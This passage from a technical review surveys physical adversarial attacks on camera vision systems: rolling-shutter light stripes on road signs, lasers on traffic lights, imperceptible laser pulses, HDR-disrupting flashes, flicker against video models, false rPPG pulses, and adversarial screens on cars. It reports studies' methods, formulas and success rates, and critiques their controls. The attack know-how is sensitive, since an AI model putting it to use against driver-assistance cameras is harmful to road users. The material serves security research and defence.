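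Guo and colleagues varied the exposure time on a one-tenth-scale model of the road. At 1/750 second or shorter, the targeted attack worked over the whole range of distances. At 1/500 second, it worked only within the equivalent of 17.5 meters, and at 1/250 second it never worked. They argue that the need for short exposures hardly limits the attack, because cameras on moving vehicles usually need exposures below 1/500 second to avoid motion blur.

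That argument applies to daytime driving. In dimmer light, exposures of 9 milliseconds or more, as in the SLAP tests, would erase GhostStripe's stripes. The lamp is too weak for the brightest conditions. Success on the scale model fell as ambient light increased, and Guo and colleagues say an attacker should avoid signs in direct sunlight. GhostStripe therefore suits almost the opposite conditions from SLAP, which worked at dusk and failed in daylight.

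Matching the camera's frame rate may also make the flicker visible to people. Guo and colleagues put the limit of human flicker perception at 50 to 90 Hz, but a signal played once per frame repeats only 30 times per second. GhostStripe1 can hide the flicker by filling the gaps between replays with more copies of the signal. GhostStripe2 plays its signal only while the shutter passes the sign, so people might notice flickering if the lamp is dark for the rest of the frame. Guo and colleagues leave a study with human observers to future work.

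*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, repeats the 94% and 97% figures. It also tests the attack on the detector that finds the sign, which the earlier experiments left unaffected, and adds a software defense.

### A laser stripe across a traffic light

Most of the light from a lamp shining on a sign never reaches the camera. A laser aimed into the lens loses very little light, so it can affect the image in daylight from much farther away. Köhler and colleagues used such a laser to disrupt object detection. According to Guo and colleagues, the stripes they recorded made detectors miss up to 75% of objects when overlaid on other images.

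Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, tried to cause a more specific error by making a red traffic light look green or a green one look red. A continuous laser tints or whitens the whole image, and in their tests a very wide stripe could stop the software from finding the traffic light at all. They therefore switched the laser on only while the shutter was passing the rows that contained the traffic light, which produced a single colored stripe across the image.

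The stripe had to be taller than the traffic light. If an edge of the stripe crossed the light, the detector's confidence fell sharply, probably because the edge broke up the light's outline. A stripe that covered the whole light barely affected detection, so the software went on to classify the color.

To find suitable stripes, Yan and colleagues simulated them on photographs. For each color channel c, the simulation computes

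new value = min(V_c + I · q_c, 255)

where V_c is the original value, I is the strength of the laser light at that point and q_c is the channel's sensitivity to the laser's color. The minimum accounts for saturation. The simulation also makes the stripe brighter on the side from which the laser shines and adds specks like those the researchers had seen in real images. A grid search then tries many combinations of brightness and direction.

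A green laser makes a lit red lamp look yellow and the dark parts of the traffic light look green. A classifier's reaction to such an image is hard to predict. In one trial, a red laser made the classifier read a green light as red over a continuous range of laser power, but the settings at which a green laser made it read a red light as green were scattered and seemed random.

The simulated test used traffic lights from 240 road photographs. The software came from Apollo, an open self-driving platform developed by the Chinese company Baidu, and had recognized all the lights correctly. With the best stripe for each light, it misread 45 of 248 red lights as green (18%) and 86 of 250 green lights as red (34%). With the single setting that worked best overall, it misread 14.5% of the red lights and 26.8% of the green ones.

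Yan and colleagues also tested real lasers on five cameras, including a model used in Tesla vehicles, and on two recognition systems. The highest average success rates were 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red. Reading red as green, the more dangerous error, was much harder to produce in both simulated and real tests. They also report success in consecutive frames against a moving vehicle from more than 40 meters away.

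Synchronization is a serious problem for this attack. If the laser pulses exactly once per frame, the stripe stays in one place, but not necessarily on the traffic light. Guo and colleagues point out that Yan and colleagues cannot control the stripe's position because they do not synchronize the laser with the start of each frame. Suppose the traffic light covers 40 rows of the example camera's image and the stripe covers 60. The stripe covers the whole light only if the pulse starts within a particular 0.4-millisecond window, about 1% of the time between frames. If the camera runs at 29.97 frames per second and the laser pulses at 30, the stripe covers the whole light for about 12 frames and takes another 33 seconds to return.

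### Laser pulses that observers may not notice

A laser shining into a camera can be conspicuous to people nearby. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, reduced its visible brightness with very short pulses. To a person, a laser that is on for a fraction D of the time looks only D times as bright as a continuous one, but a camera row that is collecting light during a pulse receives the whole pulse.

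A pulse shorter than the delay between rows affects every row that is collecting light at that moment. In the laptop camera used, this was 37 rows. The search divides the frame into blocks of 37 rows and sets whether the laser fires during each one. Its goal is to raise the classifier's error, averaged over all possible starting times, with as few pulses as possible. Four pulses affect about 150 rows, which would be a fifth of a 720-row image.

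To estimate whether people would see the laser, Stein and Stern calculated how bright it appears to someone standing at an angle θ from the camera's axis:

L = D · e · 683 · V · S · L_bᵀ · h(θ)

Here e is the intensity of the laser while it is on, V is the eye's sensitivity to the laser's color, and 683 converts physical power into units of visible light. L_b is the brightness of the background, and S and the exponent T are constants from a model of glare. The function h describes how much light scatters inside the eye:

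h(θ) = 10/θ³ + (5/θ² + 0.1p/θ) · (1 + (A/62.5)²) + 0.0025p

with θ in degrees, the observer's age A in years and the eye's pigmentation p. Observers begin to notice the laser when its contrast with the background, (L − L_b)/L_b, reaches a threshold C. Solving for D gives the largest share of time for which the laser can be on without being noticed:

D = L_b^(1−T) · (C + 1) / (e · 683 · V · S · h(θ))

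For a 30-year-old with p = 0.5, h is 0.34 at 5 degrees and 0.036 at 15 degrees. The laser can therefore be on for almost ten times as long if it only has to go unnoticed by people at least 15 degrees from the axis.

In the physical test, a laser next to a coffee mug pointed at the camera. Four 1-microsecond pulses per frame, which meant the laser was on for 0.012% of the time, caused a wrong label in 85% of 254 trials. The researchers calculated that the laser would be invisible from more than about 5 degrees off the axis. With pulses of about 70 microseconds, or 0.84% of the time, the success rate approached 98%, but the zone in which people could see the laser grew to 15 degrees. Each longer pulse affects only two or three more rows, so the improvement probably came from more light in each row.

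This calculation is the only evidence for the claim that nobody notices the laser. Stein and Stern report no test with observers, and neither does the later journal paper, *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The formula for h comes from research on glare from lights outside a person's direct line of sight, so someone who looked straight at the source might still see it. The pulses also repeat only 30 times per second, and a calculation based on average brightness does not account for visible flicker.

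All the physical results come from one mug and one camera in a room without ambient light. Neither paper reports how often the classifier recognized the mug in that room with the laser off, or how well random pulses would have worked. Unlike GhostStripe's road test, the experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the computed sequence from that of the bright stripes.

### What the attacker must know about the camera

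All of these attacks depend on details of the camera that a projector attack with a still pattern can largely ignore:

| Attack | Known in advance | Measured or estimated on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Flickering LEDs (Sayles and colleagues) | Delay between rows, approximate color response | Exposure time, ambient light |
| GhostStripe1 (Guo and colleagues) | Frame rate, delay between rows, focal length, sensor size, resolution, height of the camera | Exposure time, distance to the car |
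| GhostStripe2 (Guo and colleagues) | As for GhostStripe1 | As for GhostStripe1, plus the start of each frame |
| Stripe on a traffic light (Yan and colleagues) | Frame rate, color response, appearance of the traffic light in the camera's image | Direction to the lens |
| Pulsed laser (Stein and Stern) | Delay between rows, frame duration, exposure time | Direction to the lens |

An attacker can find many of a camera's fixed properties in a datasheet or measure them on another camera of the same model. The exposure time is harder to determine because the camera keeps adjusting it. Guo and colleagues suggest estimating it from the ambient light, and their tests indicate that a rough estimate is enough. Signals computed for exposures between 1/750 and 1/2000 second worked over a wide range of actual exposures, as long as the actual exposure stayed below 1/500 second.

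An attacker cannot learn from a datasheet when a frame starts. Sayles and colleagues, and Stein and Stern, avoid the problem by averaging over all possible starting times, which works because they need only a single misread image. GhostStripe1 does not control the position of the stripes. Only GhostStripe2 measures the start of the frame, which requires a sensor inside the car. A camera that starts its exposures at random times would remove the regular timing GhostStripe relies on, and a global shutter would remove the stripes.

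## Light that changes between exposures and between frames

A global shutter removes the stripes, but light that changes between the exposures of a temporal HDR camera can still corrupt the picture. Slower changes, from one frame to the next, can mislead software that interprets video.

### Temporal HDR and steady light

No single exposure suits a scene with both deep shadow and bright sky. A camera with temporal HDR therefore takes a short exposure, which keeps detail in the bright areas, and one or more longer ones, which collect enough light from the dark areas. The ISP aligns the exposures and fuses them into one picture. It then applies tone mapping, which compresses the wide brightness range to that of an ordinary image.

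HDR fusion works only if the lighting stays the same across exposures. Camera engineers already knew that ordinary LED flicker can disrupt it. Domeke and colleagues did this deliberately by pointing a pulsing flashlight at cameras, an attack they call FLASH ("Fusion-Level Attack by Saturating HDR").

Some sensors use exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a camera takes these back to back, a very brief pulse at a random moment during the sequence has an 88% chance of falling in the longest exposure (50 of 57.05 milliseconds), an 11% chance of falling in the middle one and a 1% chance of falling in the shortest. The exposure that catches the pulse then shows a brighter scene than the other two.

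In simplified notation, the light that the attack adds to exposure b is

Q_b = E · ∫ p(t) dt, taken over the exposure time T_b

Here p(t) is the lamp's output at time t, from 0 for off to 1 for full, and E is the strength of its light at the camera. E falls with the square of the distance and as the beam turns away from the lens. Domeke and colleagues say the attack requires Q_b to differ sufficiently between at least two exposures. Steady light also makes Q_b differ, because a longer exposure collects more of it, but the camera corrects for exposure time. The attack therefore depends on differences in Q_b / T_b, the added light per millisecond of exposure.

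Suppose the lamp gives a very brief pulse every 10 milliseconds. The 50-millisecond exposure always contains five pulses, so it records the lamp at its average brightness. The 6.25-millisecond exposure contains one pulse 62.5% of the time and none the rest of the time. The 0.8-millisecond exposure contains a pulse only 8% of the time, but when it does, it records the lamp at 12.5 times its average brightness.

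The attacker can keep the pulses at the same points in every frame without knowing when the exposures start, by setting the pulse rate to a whole multiple of the frame rate. As with GhostStripe1, however, the attacker cannot choose those points.

### Why added light can darken the picture

Domeke and colleagues describe three ways in which fusion can go wrong. Many methods estimate the brightness of each point in the scene with a weighted average:

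estimate = Σ w_b · (I_b / T_b) / Σ w_b

I_b is the reading in exposure b, and w_b is its weight. If the flash adds brightness F to exposure k alone, the estimate rises by F · w_k / Σ w_b. This makes the fused picture too bright, and tone mapping may darken the whole picture to compensate, leaving parts of the scene that received little of the added light darker than they would be without the flash.

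The second possibility is that the flash saturates the long exposure. Suppose a dark wall has a reading of 200 out of 255 in the 50-millisecond exposure, but only 25 and 3 in the other two. If the flash pushes the long reading to 255, the software discards it as unreliable and has to rebuild that part of the image from the two weak readings, which are very noisy.

Other cameras blend the exposures directly, with weights that favor good contrast, strong color and medium brightness. This method does not divide by the exposure time, so the picture turns dark if the overexposed long exposure loses its weight and the short ones dominate.

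Because the fusion software is proprietary, Domeke and colleagues could not check which of these explanations applies to a given camera.

### Tests on seven cameras

The researchers tested seven cameras in a dimly lit room, with the flashlight 2 meters away and pointing at the lens. They compared FLASH with two controls: continuous light that was equally bright at the camera, and flashes at random frequencies. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 50% or 80% darker under FLASH than under each control. Domeke and colleagues call a drop of 80% "extreme darkening".

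| Camera | 50% darker than continuous light | 80% darker than continuous light | 50% darker than random flashing | 80% darker than random flashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 27.0% | 1.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% |
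| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The iPhone's picture alternated between very dark and very bright. Compared with continuous light, half of its frames showed extreme darkening, yet the median frame was about three times as bright. The rate of extreme darkening was lower when measured against random flashing, probably because random flashes left some of the control frames dark too.

For the Wyze home security camera, Domeke and colleagues also give brightness values from an example of each condition: 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under continuous light, 81.5 under random flashing and 9.0 under FLASH. The pulsing flashlight made the picture slightly darker than no flashlight at all. However, the picture with no added light would also count as extreme darkening, because 11.2 is 84% below 68.2. The camera's 33.7% rate thus describes frames in which the flashlight failed to brighten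 a dark room, which is a milder failure than a well-lit scene going black.

The Wyze camera also turned on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all 10 FLASH trials and in none of the 10 trials with each control. It evidently registered the scene as too dark even though a flashlight was shining into its lens. The difference from the controls is good evidence that the pulse timing mattered, at least for this model.

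It is less certain that HDR fusion caused the darkening. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera took a single exposure per frame, yet 27.0% and 30.3% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under the two controls. Those rates are close to the Wyze camera's. The main difference was that few of the HQ Camera's frames were 80% darker. Automatic exposure could explain part of the effect in every camera, because it will set the wrong exposure if it measures a pulsing lamp at the wrong moments. Domeke and colleagues accept that strong light can disturb cameras without HDR. Testing one camera with HDR on and then off would have separated the two causes, but they report no such test.

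The attack should not transfer directly to sensors that record bright and dark areas at the same time, such as those with two photodiodes of different sensitivity in each pixel. For cameras that take exposures in sequence, the researchers propose discarding any exposure that is inconsistent with the rest, then fusing the others.

### Distance, daylight and a parked car

In a computer simulation of the attack, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 meters and weakened as the beam turned away from the camera. At 4 meters on a simulated night, a tenfold increase in the lamp's power raised the darkening from 15% to 80%. In simulated daylight, the same increase changed the brightness by less than 4%, and even the closest position changed it by no more than about 8%.

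Even weak room lighting suppressed the effect in the physical tests. On the iPhone, the flashlight raised the median brightness by 60 units in complete darkness, but lowered it by 6 units in a dim room (27 lux) and by 4.5 units at 239 lux. The distance test also measured brightening, which fell from 61 units at 2 meters to 13 at 8 meters, so it does not show how far away a flashlight could still darken a picture.

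Domeke and colleagues also tested a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. They placed the flashlight 3 meters in front of the camera at the same height, which their earlier tests had shown to be favorable. OpenPilot displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red, blocked path when an object was in front of the car, but it displayed neither under FLASH.

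In the recorded video, the effect varied by object. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23 of 100 frames, and the cone's contrast with the background fell by 90.8% in the worst frame. In the median frame, though, the cone was more than three times as bright as normal. The speed limit sign and the pedestrian became brighter in every frame. The pedestrian's measured contrast also increased, although glare and a dark horizontal band hid part of the road.

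The only control in this test was a flashlight that was switched off. A steady beam into the lens from 3 meters might also have removed the path from the display, but this was not tested. The dark band could be a rolling-shutter stripe, which can occur without HDR. Domeke and colleagues do not claim that object detection, planning or braking failed. They had no access to OpenPilot's internal decisions, and the car did not move.

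### Flicker that misleads video models

An action-recognition model takes a whole clip as input, so an attacker can spread a perturbation over time. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) mainly attacks I3D, which classifies a 90-frame clip (three seconds at 30 frames per second) as one of 400 actions, such as ironing or juggling.

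Their attack shifts the color of each frame as a whole. Every pixel in a frame gets the same offset, with one value each for red, green and blue, so 270 numbers describe the perturbation of a 90-frame clip. With full access to the model, the search minimizes, in simplified notation,

λ · [β₁ · D₁(δ) + β₂ · D₂(δ)] + average over n of ℓ(F(Xₙ + δ), yₙ)

Xₙ is a training clip, yₙ its correct action, F the model and δ the list of offsets. The loss ℓ falls to zero once the model scores some wrong action above the correct one by a set margin. After that, the search only tries to make the flicker less visible. The weight λ balances the two aims, and β₁ and β₂ balance two measures of visibility:

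D₁ = average of δₜ²

D₂ = average of (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + average of (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²

The averages run over all frames and colors. D₁ limits the offsets' size, which Pony and colleagues call thickness. D₂ limits roughness. Its first term penalizes differences between consecutive frames, which people see as flicker, and its second penalizes sudden reversals.

The two measures conflict. For a clip of a juggler, minimizing only the thickness gave offsets that averaged 2.97% of the brightness range. Minimizing only the roughness gave larger offsets, averaging 7.45%, but Pony and colleagues found them harder to notice because the color changed more gradually.

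They first added the offsets to video files. The success rate is the share of videos that I3D misclassified:

| Perturbation | Success rate | Average offset |
|---|---|---|
| Computed for a single video | 100% | 1.0% |
| Computed for all videos of one action | 90.2% | 13.0% |
| Computed for all videos | 93.0% | 15.5% |
| Computed for all videos, any starting point | 83.1% | 18.0% |

An attack with a real lamp has to use the version that works from any starting point, because the attacker does not know which frame the model will treat as the first. The search for this pattern shifts it in time by a random amount at every step, much as the LED attack on photographs averages over the lamp's timing.

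Each frame shows a normal scene with a uniform tint, as if the lighting had changed slightly. It has no suspicious shape or texture, so inspecting the frames one at a time would reveal little. When Pony and colleagues took the pattern that had succeeded 93.0% of the time and shuffled its offsets across frames and colors, the success rate fell to 42.0%. The shuffled pattern had the same values, so their arrangement accounted for more than half of the errors.

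I3D was also sensitive to flicker in general. A random pattern that switched between the lowest and highest offsets fooled it on 48.0% of videos. At a quarter of the maximum offset, the random pattern fooled it on 12.2% of videos and the computed pattern on 26.2%. When patterns computed for one of three other video models were tested on another of the three, they fooled it on 56% to 75% of videos. Random flicker fooled these models on at most 58%.

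### The experiment with an LED bulb

Pony and colleagues then played their patterns through a colored LED bulb that they controlled over Wi-Fi, while a person performed actions in front of a camera. They used about half the bulb's maximum brightness as a baseline, like the gray light in the projector attacks, and varied the light above and below it. They also corrected for the difference between the bulb's colors and the camera's color response. Smooth patterns helped because the bulb took time to change.

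One version of the attack used a pattern computed for the scene from a recording made beforehand. In one example, I3D's label for a person ironing changed to "drawing" after the attack began. The change was delayed because the model's 90-frame buffer first had to fill with affected frames, and the correct label also took a while to return after the attack ended. The other version used a general pattern computed without knowledge of the scene. People in the room could see this flicker.

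The main paper gives no success rate for the bulb, only example videos and a graph of the ironing case. The 93% and 83% rates therefore apply only to edited files. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) uses a flickering LED as its example of a physical attack on action recognition, but these demonstrations cannot show how often such an attack would work.

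The rate may also be lower in a room because the effect of a real bulb varies with the reflectance and distance of each surface, whereas every pixel in an edited file gets the same offset. A camera's automatic exposure and color correction can also cancel some of the slower changes.

### A false pulse in a video of a face

Software can also estimate a person's heart rate from video, a technique called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. The software measures the color of the face in each frame and looks for a regular rhythm.

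A lamp whose brightness varies rhythmically can add a false pulse to video of a face. Speth, Vance and colleagues (2022), in *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, presented the first such attacks, by adding faint periodic noise to video files and by placing LEDs near people's faces. The lamp has to be close so that its changes in brightness outweigh the real pulse in the reflected light.

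A false pulse is much easier to time than rolling-shutter stripes. At 180 beats per minute, it is a 3 Hz variation. By the contrast formula for a flickering lamp, even a 33-millisecond exposure preserves 98% of that variation, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records ten frames per beat. The attacker needs no white-box search, because the desired signal is just a rhythm at the chosen rate. A single frame contains no pulse, real or false, so checking frames separately cannot expose the attack.

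Pulse software can also fail without an attacker. *Hallucinated Heartbeats* by Speth, Vance and colleagues (2023) reports failures on videos that do not show a live person. These failures matter if a face recognition system uses the pulse to tell a person from a mask. The *Oulu Remote-photoplethysmography Physical Domain Attacks Database (ORPDAD)* (2024) contains test videos of three groups of physical attacks: changes in lighting, movement and hiding part of the face.

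### Emergency lights and object detectors

Flashing lights can also disrupt vision systems by accident. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) looked for a technical explanation for 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause, but neither the car industry nor the US road safety agency NHTSA had published the technical factors.

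The researchers mounted emergency lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with seven commercial driver-assistance cameras, including the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. They ran four widely used object detectors on the videos. In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they dropped below 0.4. A system that ignores detections with scores below 0.5 would miss the car in those frames.

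Feldman and colleagues attribute the drops to lens flare, stray light that scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colors in the image. To test the connection with the flashing, they measured one of the lamps with a light sensor. Its output peaked at a frequency of about 1.3 Hz, and so did the confidence of all four detectors. The confidence had no such peak when the lamp was off. This is convincing evidence that the lamp caused the swings. However, they did not test a steady lamp of the same brightness, which might have kept the confidence low the whole time.

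The effect varied with the lamp. Under a blue lamp, the detector Faster R-CNN still found the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames. Under a red and blue lamp, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Three tracking programs, which link detections from one frame to the next, did not make up for the losses.

The swings in confidence were larger in the dark. In one series of videos, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Longer exposures also increased the swings, but the frame rate made no difference. Rolling-shutter stripes, by contrast, need short exposures.

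Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish why the Teslas crashed, because they tested open-source detectors rather than the software in the cars. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights, but it did not confirm their explanation.

The 14 flash patterns in the study were presets on two lamps sold online. They were not designed to fool a detector, and the researchers did not search for a more harmful pattern. Feldman and colleagues warn that someone could still use such a lamp deliberately, either against any passing car or against a particular one. They call the second case a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker chooses the car, not the wrong label.

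## Screens: adversarial patches, billboards and briefly shown road signs

A screen can show any picture and replace it dozens of times per second, whereas a flashing lamp can only change how a scene looks. An attacker can display a computed pattern that makes a model fail, or an ordinary picture of a road sign that the model recognizes correctly.

### What a screen adds

Unlike a projector, a screen can darken part of an object as well as brighten it, because its panel covers the surface and is nearly black when the pixels are off. The panel also hides the object's own color, which makes much of a projector-camera model unnecessary.

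Screens can also show many colors that printers cannot. Attackers who print their patterns often include a non-printability score in the calculation, which, as Wang and colleagues explain, measures how far the pattern's colors are from those a printer can produce. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, left this score out because they showed their patterns on screens attached to a car. The camera still records somewhat different colors from those in the file, because its color filters do not match the screen's red, green and blue.

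The biggest advantage of a screen over a printed patch is that the attacker can change the picture to suit the camera's position. A printed patch has to work from every direction with one pattern, while a screen can show one pattern to a camera behind the car and another to a camera at its side.

### Sunlight, glare and viewing angle

Luminance, measured in candelas per square meter, describes how bright a surface looks from a given direction. A matte surface that reflects a fraction r of the light falling on it has the luminance r · E / π, where E is the illuminance in lux. A screen adds its own light to this:

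luminance of screen = emitted luminance + r · E / π

Suppose a television emits 400 candelas per square meter when it shows white, and an LED billboard emits 6,000. The table compares this emitted light with a sheet of white paper that reflects 80% of the ambient light:

| Ambient light | Television | LED billboard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 16 times as bright as the paper | 236 times |
| 1,000 lux | 1.6 times | 24 times |
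| 10,000 lux | 16% as bright | 2.4 times |
| 50,000 lux | 3% as bright | 47% |

The television is about as bright as white paper under 1,570 lux, so it has little advantage over the 1,500-lux projector in the earlier example. In strong sunlight, a camera that sets its exposure for the surroundings records the television's white as darker than black paint. In dim light, a screen at full brightness can saturate the image, but the attacker can prevent this by turning the screen down.

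The panel also reflects sunlight. If it scatters 1% of the light that reaches it, 50,000 lux adds 159 candelas per square meter to every part of the picture. The television's white is then only 3.5 times as bright as its black, compared with about 126 times at 1,000 lux. A glossy panel can also act as a mirror. The sky's reflection covers the pattern with a pale haze, and the sun's can hide it completely.

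A flat screen appears half as wide when viewed 60 degrees from head-on. Many liquid-crystal screens also lose contrast and change color at such angles. The camera cannot see the picture at all beyond 90 degrees, so an attacker who wants to cover several sides of a car needs several screens.

### Pulsed light and moiré

Many screens reduce their brightness by rapidly switching the backlight on and off. With a short exposure, a camera may catch mostly the bright or mostly the dark part of this cycle. Moggridge (2025), in *Avoiding Temporal Error in the Measurement of Modulated Displays*, measured an LED that pulsed 45 times per second and was on 20% of the time. Repeated luminance readings had a standard deviation of 85% with a spectrometer and 49% with an imaging colorimeter. With steady light, the figures were 0.07% and 0.04%.

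The readings varied so much because the LED is dark for 17.8 milliseconds of each 22.2-millisecond cycle. An 8-millisecond exposure that starts at a random moment therefore has a 44% chance of recording no light from the LED. Moggridge recommends an exposure at least 100 times as long as the pulse cycle, but for most screens a camera cannot use an exposure that long in daylight.

Screen backlights usually pulse faster than 45 Hz, but they can still leave stripes. The example camera from the section on rolling shutters starts its rows 20 microseconds apart. If it films a screen whose backlight pulses at 240 Hz and is on for half of each cycle, using an exposure of 1 millisecond, the screen has a dark band every 208 rows, and about 54 rows in each band receive no light from the screen. A distant screen that covers only 100 rows could lose half of its pattern this way. Running the backlight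 at full brightness often avoids the pulsing, but LED billboards generally use pulses to set the brightness of each lamp.

Screen refresh causes problems only while the picture is changing. A 60 Hz screen takes up to 17 milliseconds to replace one picture with the next, and a photograph taken during this time may show part of each.

Moiré is a set of false bands that appears when the grid of screen pixels nearly matches the grid of camera pixels. If neighboring screen pixels are s camera pixels apart in the image, with s close to 1, the bands are

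1 / |1/s − 1|

camera pixels apart. Consider a billboard with lamps 10 millimeters apart and a camera in which an object 1 meter wide at a distance of 10 meters covers 100 pixels. At 9 meters, the bands are 10 camera pixels apart, and at 9.5 meters they are 20 apart. They therefore change as a car approaches, and a pattern computed without them may fail at some distances. A television's pixels are much closer together. Beyond a few meters, each camera pixel averages many of them, and the moiré disappears.

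### The delay between seeing and showing

A screen that responds to the camera's position must locate the camera, choose or compute a picture, and display it. If this takes 100 milliseconds, a camera on a car passing at 50 kilometers per hour moves 1.4 meters in that time. At a distance of 20 meters, the camera's direction from the screen changes by up to 4 degrees, which hardly matters if each pattern covers a wide range of angles. At 4 meters, it changes by up to 20 degrees, and the screen may still be showing the pattern for the previous range.

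### Screens on a car

Hoory and colleagues attached flat screens to the back and left side of a car to try to stop the object detector YOLOv2 from recognizing it. They computed the patterns shown on the screens using a white-box method.

To prepare the training images, the researchers filmed around the car and cut the video into 471 frames. They marked the corners of the screens in each frame by hand so that a program could paste a pattern exactly onto the screens in the right perspective. At every step, the program randomly changed the pattern's brightness and contrast, added noise, ran the detector, and adjusted the pattern.

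YOLOv2 gives each possible box an objectness score o, which measures how likely the box is to contain any object, and a probability q for each class. In simplified notation, one version of the search minimizes

α · TV(p) + max over boxes of (o · q_car)

TV is the smoothness penalty that SLAP also used, and α is its weight. Two other versions use o or q_car alone instead of the product. Reducing o should make the detector miss the object, while reducing q_car should make the detector give it another label.

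Some patterns made YOLOv2 call the car a "bus" or "truck". Hoory and colleagues counted this as a success, but a driving system might respond to a truck much as it would to a car. They therefore also computed patterns with a sum over related classes:

α · TV(p) + sum over y in {car, bus, truck} of max over boxes of (o · q_y)

For this version, a frame counted as a success only if YOLOv2 reported none of the three vehicles.

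To decide how many patterns to use, the researchers began with one for the whole range of viewing angles. They then split the training frames into two ranges, computed patterns for each, and tested whether the success rate rose. They kept splitting until it stopped rising.

### Switching patterns or adding a screen

The main tests took place in an underground parking lot, with a phone moving around the car at a distance of 4 meters. The success rate is the share of video frames in which YOLOv2 did not report a car:

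| View | Patterns over the range | Objectness alone | Class alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | 1 | 0% | 9.5% | 90% |
| Left side | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Back | 1 | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% |
| Back | 2 | 40.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| Back | 3 | 29.4% | 35.4% | 63.7% |
| Back | 4 | 25.1% | 17.4% | 51.9% |

The often-quoted 90% comes from a static pattern. When the researchers used two patterns on the left side, the rate fell to 12%. At the back, switching between two patterns raised the best result from 74% to 81%, but the 81% is the highest of 12 rates, and only two of the three versions of the search produced a gain.

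A second screen helped much more. With unchanging patterns and the product version, one screen on the back achieved 43.4%, while screens on the back and left side achieved 74.0%. The experiment is good evidence that placing patches where the camera can see them helps, but only weak evidence that changing them during the attack does.

Further division probably failed because it left fewer training frames for each pattern. The researchers had no sensor to locate the camera and switched the patterns by hand, so they did not test the delay described above.

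Combining the best patterns for both views gave 80% over a full quarter circle. The stricter version, which also had to avoid the labels "bus" and "truck", reached 72%, and YOLOv2 mostly detected a cake, boat, person or traffic light instead.

Hoory and colleagues do not report how often YOLOv2 missed the car with the screens blank, but the patterns that targeted objectness alone never hid the car when it was viewed from the left. The screens and their light were evidently not enough to cause the errors from that side, so the 90% figure is convincing evidence that the computed pattern mattered.

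The patterns worked less well under other conditions. On two other car models, the success rate was 71% for the one that looked more like the training car and 51% for the other. Outdoors at noon on a sunny day, the best rate was 23.2%. The patterns hid the car from YOLOv3 in at most 13.8% of frames and did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN.

### Computing a new pattern for each scene

An attacker can train a second neural network to produce a pattern for the scene in view, instead of choosing from a few stored ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *DynamicPAE* to hide people from object detectors. Their generator creates each patch from a picture of the whole scene, a closer picture of the area around the patch, and the patch's position.

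Such a generator tends to learn a single patch and produce it every time. During training, the program moves and distorts the patch at random to imitate real conditions, and these changes affect the detector's score so much that the generator learns little about how the scene matters. Hu and colleagues therefore gave it an additional task. In simplified notation, training minimizes

λ · attack loss + (1 − λ) · visibility loss

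The visibility loss measures how much the patch changes the picture. When λ is 0, training rewards the generator only for reproducing the part of the scene that the patch covers, which encourages it to use information from the scene. When λ is 1, training rewards it only for fooling the detector. Training uses values of λ from 0 to 1, inclusive, and the attacker can choose λ afterwards.

The researchers compared the generator with three methods that compute one static patch for all scenes. They pasted small patches, about 5% of the size of the box around a person, into photographs from the COCO collection. An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the person fell below 0.5. The table gives the highest rate among the static methods and the generator's rate at λ = 0.8:

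| Detector | Random noise | Best static patch | Generated patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-s | 2.6% | 34.2% | 49.1% |
| YOLOv8-n | 0.7% | 25.6% | 42.0% |
| YOLOv3-m | 1.5% | 42.6% | 47.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5% | 8.1% | 18.5% |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.6% | 0.9% | 14.4% |

RT-DETR-L is a newer, transformer-based detector. Static patches worked barely better against it than random noise. The generator reached 31.2% with λ at 1, which made the patch more visible. Adapting to the scene therefore helped most where static patches failed, but the detector still found more than two thirds of the people.

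The generator takes about 11 milliseconds per patch on a laptop's graphics card. Optimizing patches for a group of 32 images in the usual way took 175 to 703 seconds, depending on the detector. In a complete system, the camera and screen would add more delay than the calculation. A camera running at 30 frames per second adds up to 33 milliseconds, and a 60 Hz screen adds up to 17 more. The total delay is then up to about 61 milliseconds, excluding any processing inside the camera or screen.

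These success rates come from edited image files and white-box attacks, although Hu and colleagues also built a prototype with a camera and display. During training, the generator received a randomly distorted copy of the detector's input image. A person carrying a screen would find it harder to get a similar image, because their own camera would normally face the opposite way from the detector's.

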